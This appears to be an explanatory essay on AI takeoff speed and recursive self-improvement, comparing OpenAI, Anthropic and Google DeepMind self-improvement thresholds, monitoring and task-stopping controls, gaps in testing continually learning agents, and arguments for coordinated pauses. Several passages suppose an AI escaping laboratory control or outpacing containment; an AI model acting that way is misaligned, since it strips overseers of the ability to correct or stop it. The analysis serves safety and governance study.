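*MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* summarises a common view of how takeoff speed should affect priorities. If takeoff is fast, the danger may not become any more obvious than it is now, so researchers should work on the hard technical problems of alignment immediately. If it is slow, the situation will change a great deal beforehand, and people should put more effort into governance and institutions.

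The speed of takeoff also affects who controls the outcome. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* notes that a fast takeoff could leave one developer in charge. A slow takeoff would involve many companies and governments, which creates more opportunities to influence events but makes it harder for anyone to control them.

The second order of events doesn't fit this choice neatly. Governments would have time to respond to accelerating research, but developers could still face a sudden jump near the end. Even if progress had been gradual until then, developers would need to have safety methods ready for systems more general than any they had tested.

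### The companies' self-improvement thresholds

AI companies have written one kind of threshold into their safety rules. The OpenAI entries below follow the April 2025 Preparedness Framework, and the Google DeepMind entries follow the September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework.

| Company and threshold | Condition, in brief | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model helps each researcher as much as a strong mid-career research engineer would | Usefulness to staff |
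| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the 2024 time, sustained for months | Ability or pace |
| Anthropic, accelerated progress | AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one | Pace |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | The model has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Pace |
| Google DeepMind, automation | The model can do all the work of any Google team improving AI, at similar cost | Ability |

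These conditions differ widely. A company could double its research pace and meet Anthropic's condition while remaining well below the fivefold pace in OpenAI's Critical threshold. Google DeepMind's rule refers to substantial acceleration, which leaves more room for judgement.

Anthropic seems close to its threshold. METR's central estimate was that the pace had risen to 1.9 times its earlier level. If AI caused 80% of that increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by a writer who works at OpenAI, reports that Anthropic told prospective investors it "may imminently meet" its definition. By the time it does, Anthropic plans to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development and to have made its AI harder to steal.

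OpenAI has already reached its lower threshold. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers self-improvement, and Thezvi quotes the company's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first High-level model it has released outside the company. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that before expanding internal use, OpenAI tested the model's behaviour, better isolated its research environments and built a central system that can stop the model's tasks.

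These thresholds would all give poor warning of a jump in generality that came from another source. A small team's brain-like system, such as the one Byrnes describes, might contribute nothing to AI research until shortly before it became highly capable. Measures of pace would also lag, because a company needs months of results to tell whether progress has accelerated. An ability test could detect the finished system sooner, if the company ran it before giving the system much freedom.

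Accumulated learning would create another gap in testing, because companies usually test a model before release, but an agent that keeps learning could acquire important abilities months later. Its developer would have to repeat the tests while the agent is in use, perhaps after every thousand jobs, and track what copies learn from one another.

The companies' rules cover both self-improvement and dangerous abilities in fields such as cybersecurity and biology. Those abilities could trigger safeguards however a system acquired them. The rules leave the largest gap for general abilities that make a system more powerful without first showing up in one of those fields.

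### Why calls for a slower pace focus on AI research

The July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" and the September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, focus on automated AI development. Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". For people who want to influence the pace of AI, a process already under way is a more practical target than an unknown component that someone may discover.

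Automated research also affects how much time people have to respond to other developments. AISI's *Technical primer*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, warns that faster development could outpace efforts to measure abilities, assess risks and test safeguards. As AI systems do more of the research, each generation also has more influence on the next, so an unnoticed fault could carry over into later models.

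Anthropic wants the world to be able to slow or pause AI development, but says a pause by one company would mostly change who is in front. A wider pause would require several leading developers, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. Verification would be harder than it is for missile silos, because training runs are much easier to hide. The developers would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides.

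*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) analyses the decision to start self-improvement when another party faces the same choice. Suppose each developer that starts creates an independent 10% risk of a disaster affecting everyone. If the rival waits, waiting too reduces the risk from 10% to zero. If the rival starts, waiting reduces the risk only from 19% to 10% and may give the rival the lead. A developer therefore has a stronger reason to wait if it can confirm that its rival is waiting.

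*Hyperdimensional* warns that fear of an uncontrollable loop could lead to rules against ordinary uses of AI in AI research. It supports laws that keep people in control of AI development, and considers losing that control a narrower risk than the one people usually debate. Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, also asks how to distinguish routine development from true self-improvement. Without that distinction, a pause could ban useful programming tools and still allow a dangerous new learning method.

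### Why takeoff speed may matter less

Yudkowsky and Soares think takeoff speed changes the urgency but not the outcome, because their argument in *If Anyone Builds It* depends only on AI systems improving until they surpass people. *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?* adds that once AI can automate all AI research, it could get out of control in a laboratory without any event that alerts the public.

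Yudkowsky and Soares compare waiting for clear signs to watching early hominids make fire and asking someone to wake you when hominids are halfway to the moon. Hominids took millions of years to get that far, and the rest of the journey took two days. This is a good argument against waiting for obvious superiority, but it doesn't show that extra time would be useless, because a slower takeoff would let researchers study more systems and correct more mistakes. To show that extra time would be useless, Yudkowsky and Soares also need the claim that lessons from weaker systems won't make much stronger ones safe, which is what Soares's sharp left turn predicts.

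In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish improving AI methods from developing useful products and from adoption, in which people and organisations change how they work. Factory owners, for example, needed decades to get the full benefit of electricity because they had to redesign their factories around it. On this much less alarming view, even a sudden jump in AI's abilities would affect the economy gradually.

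Suppose a new system could raise every firm's output by 50%, but only another 5% of firms adopted it each year. If all firms were of similar size, total output would rise by just 2.5% in the first year. Anthropic accepts part of this argument, noting that more intelligence can't immediately reveal what a drug does over decades of use.

Slow adoption limits AI companies less in their own research, because they can start using a better research system as soon as it works. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish ability from power, and argue that people can restrict what AI systems have the power to do. A research loop could then advance much faster than the economy while its effects outside the company remained limited. How long that lasted would depend on whether the company could keep the systems contained, and whether a competitor or government gave them more power.
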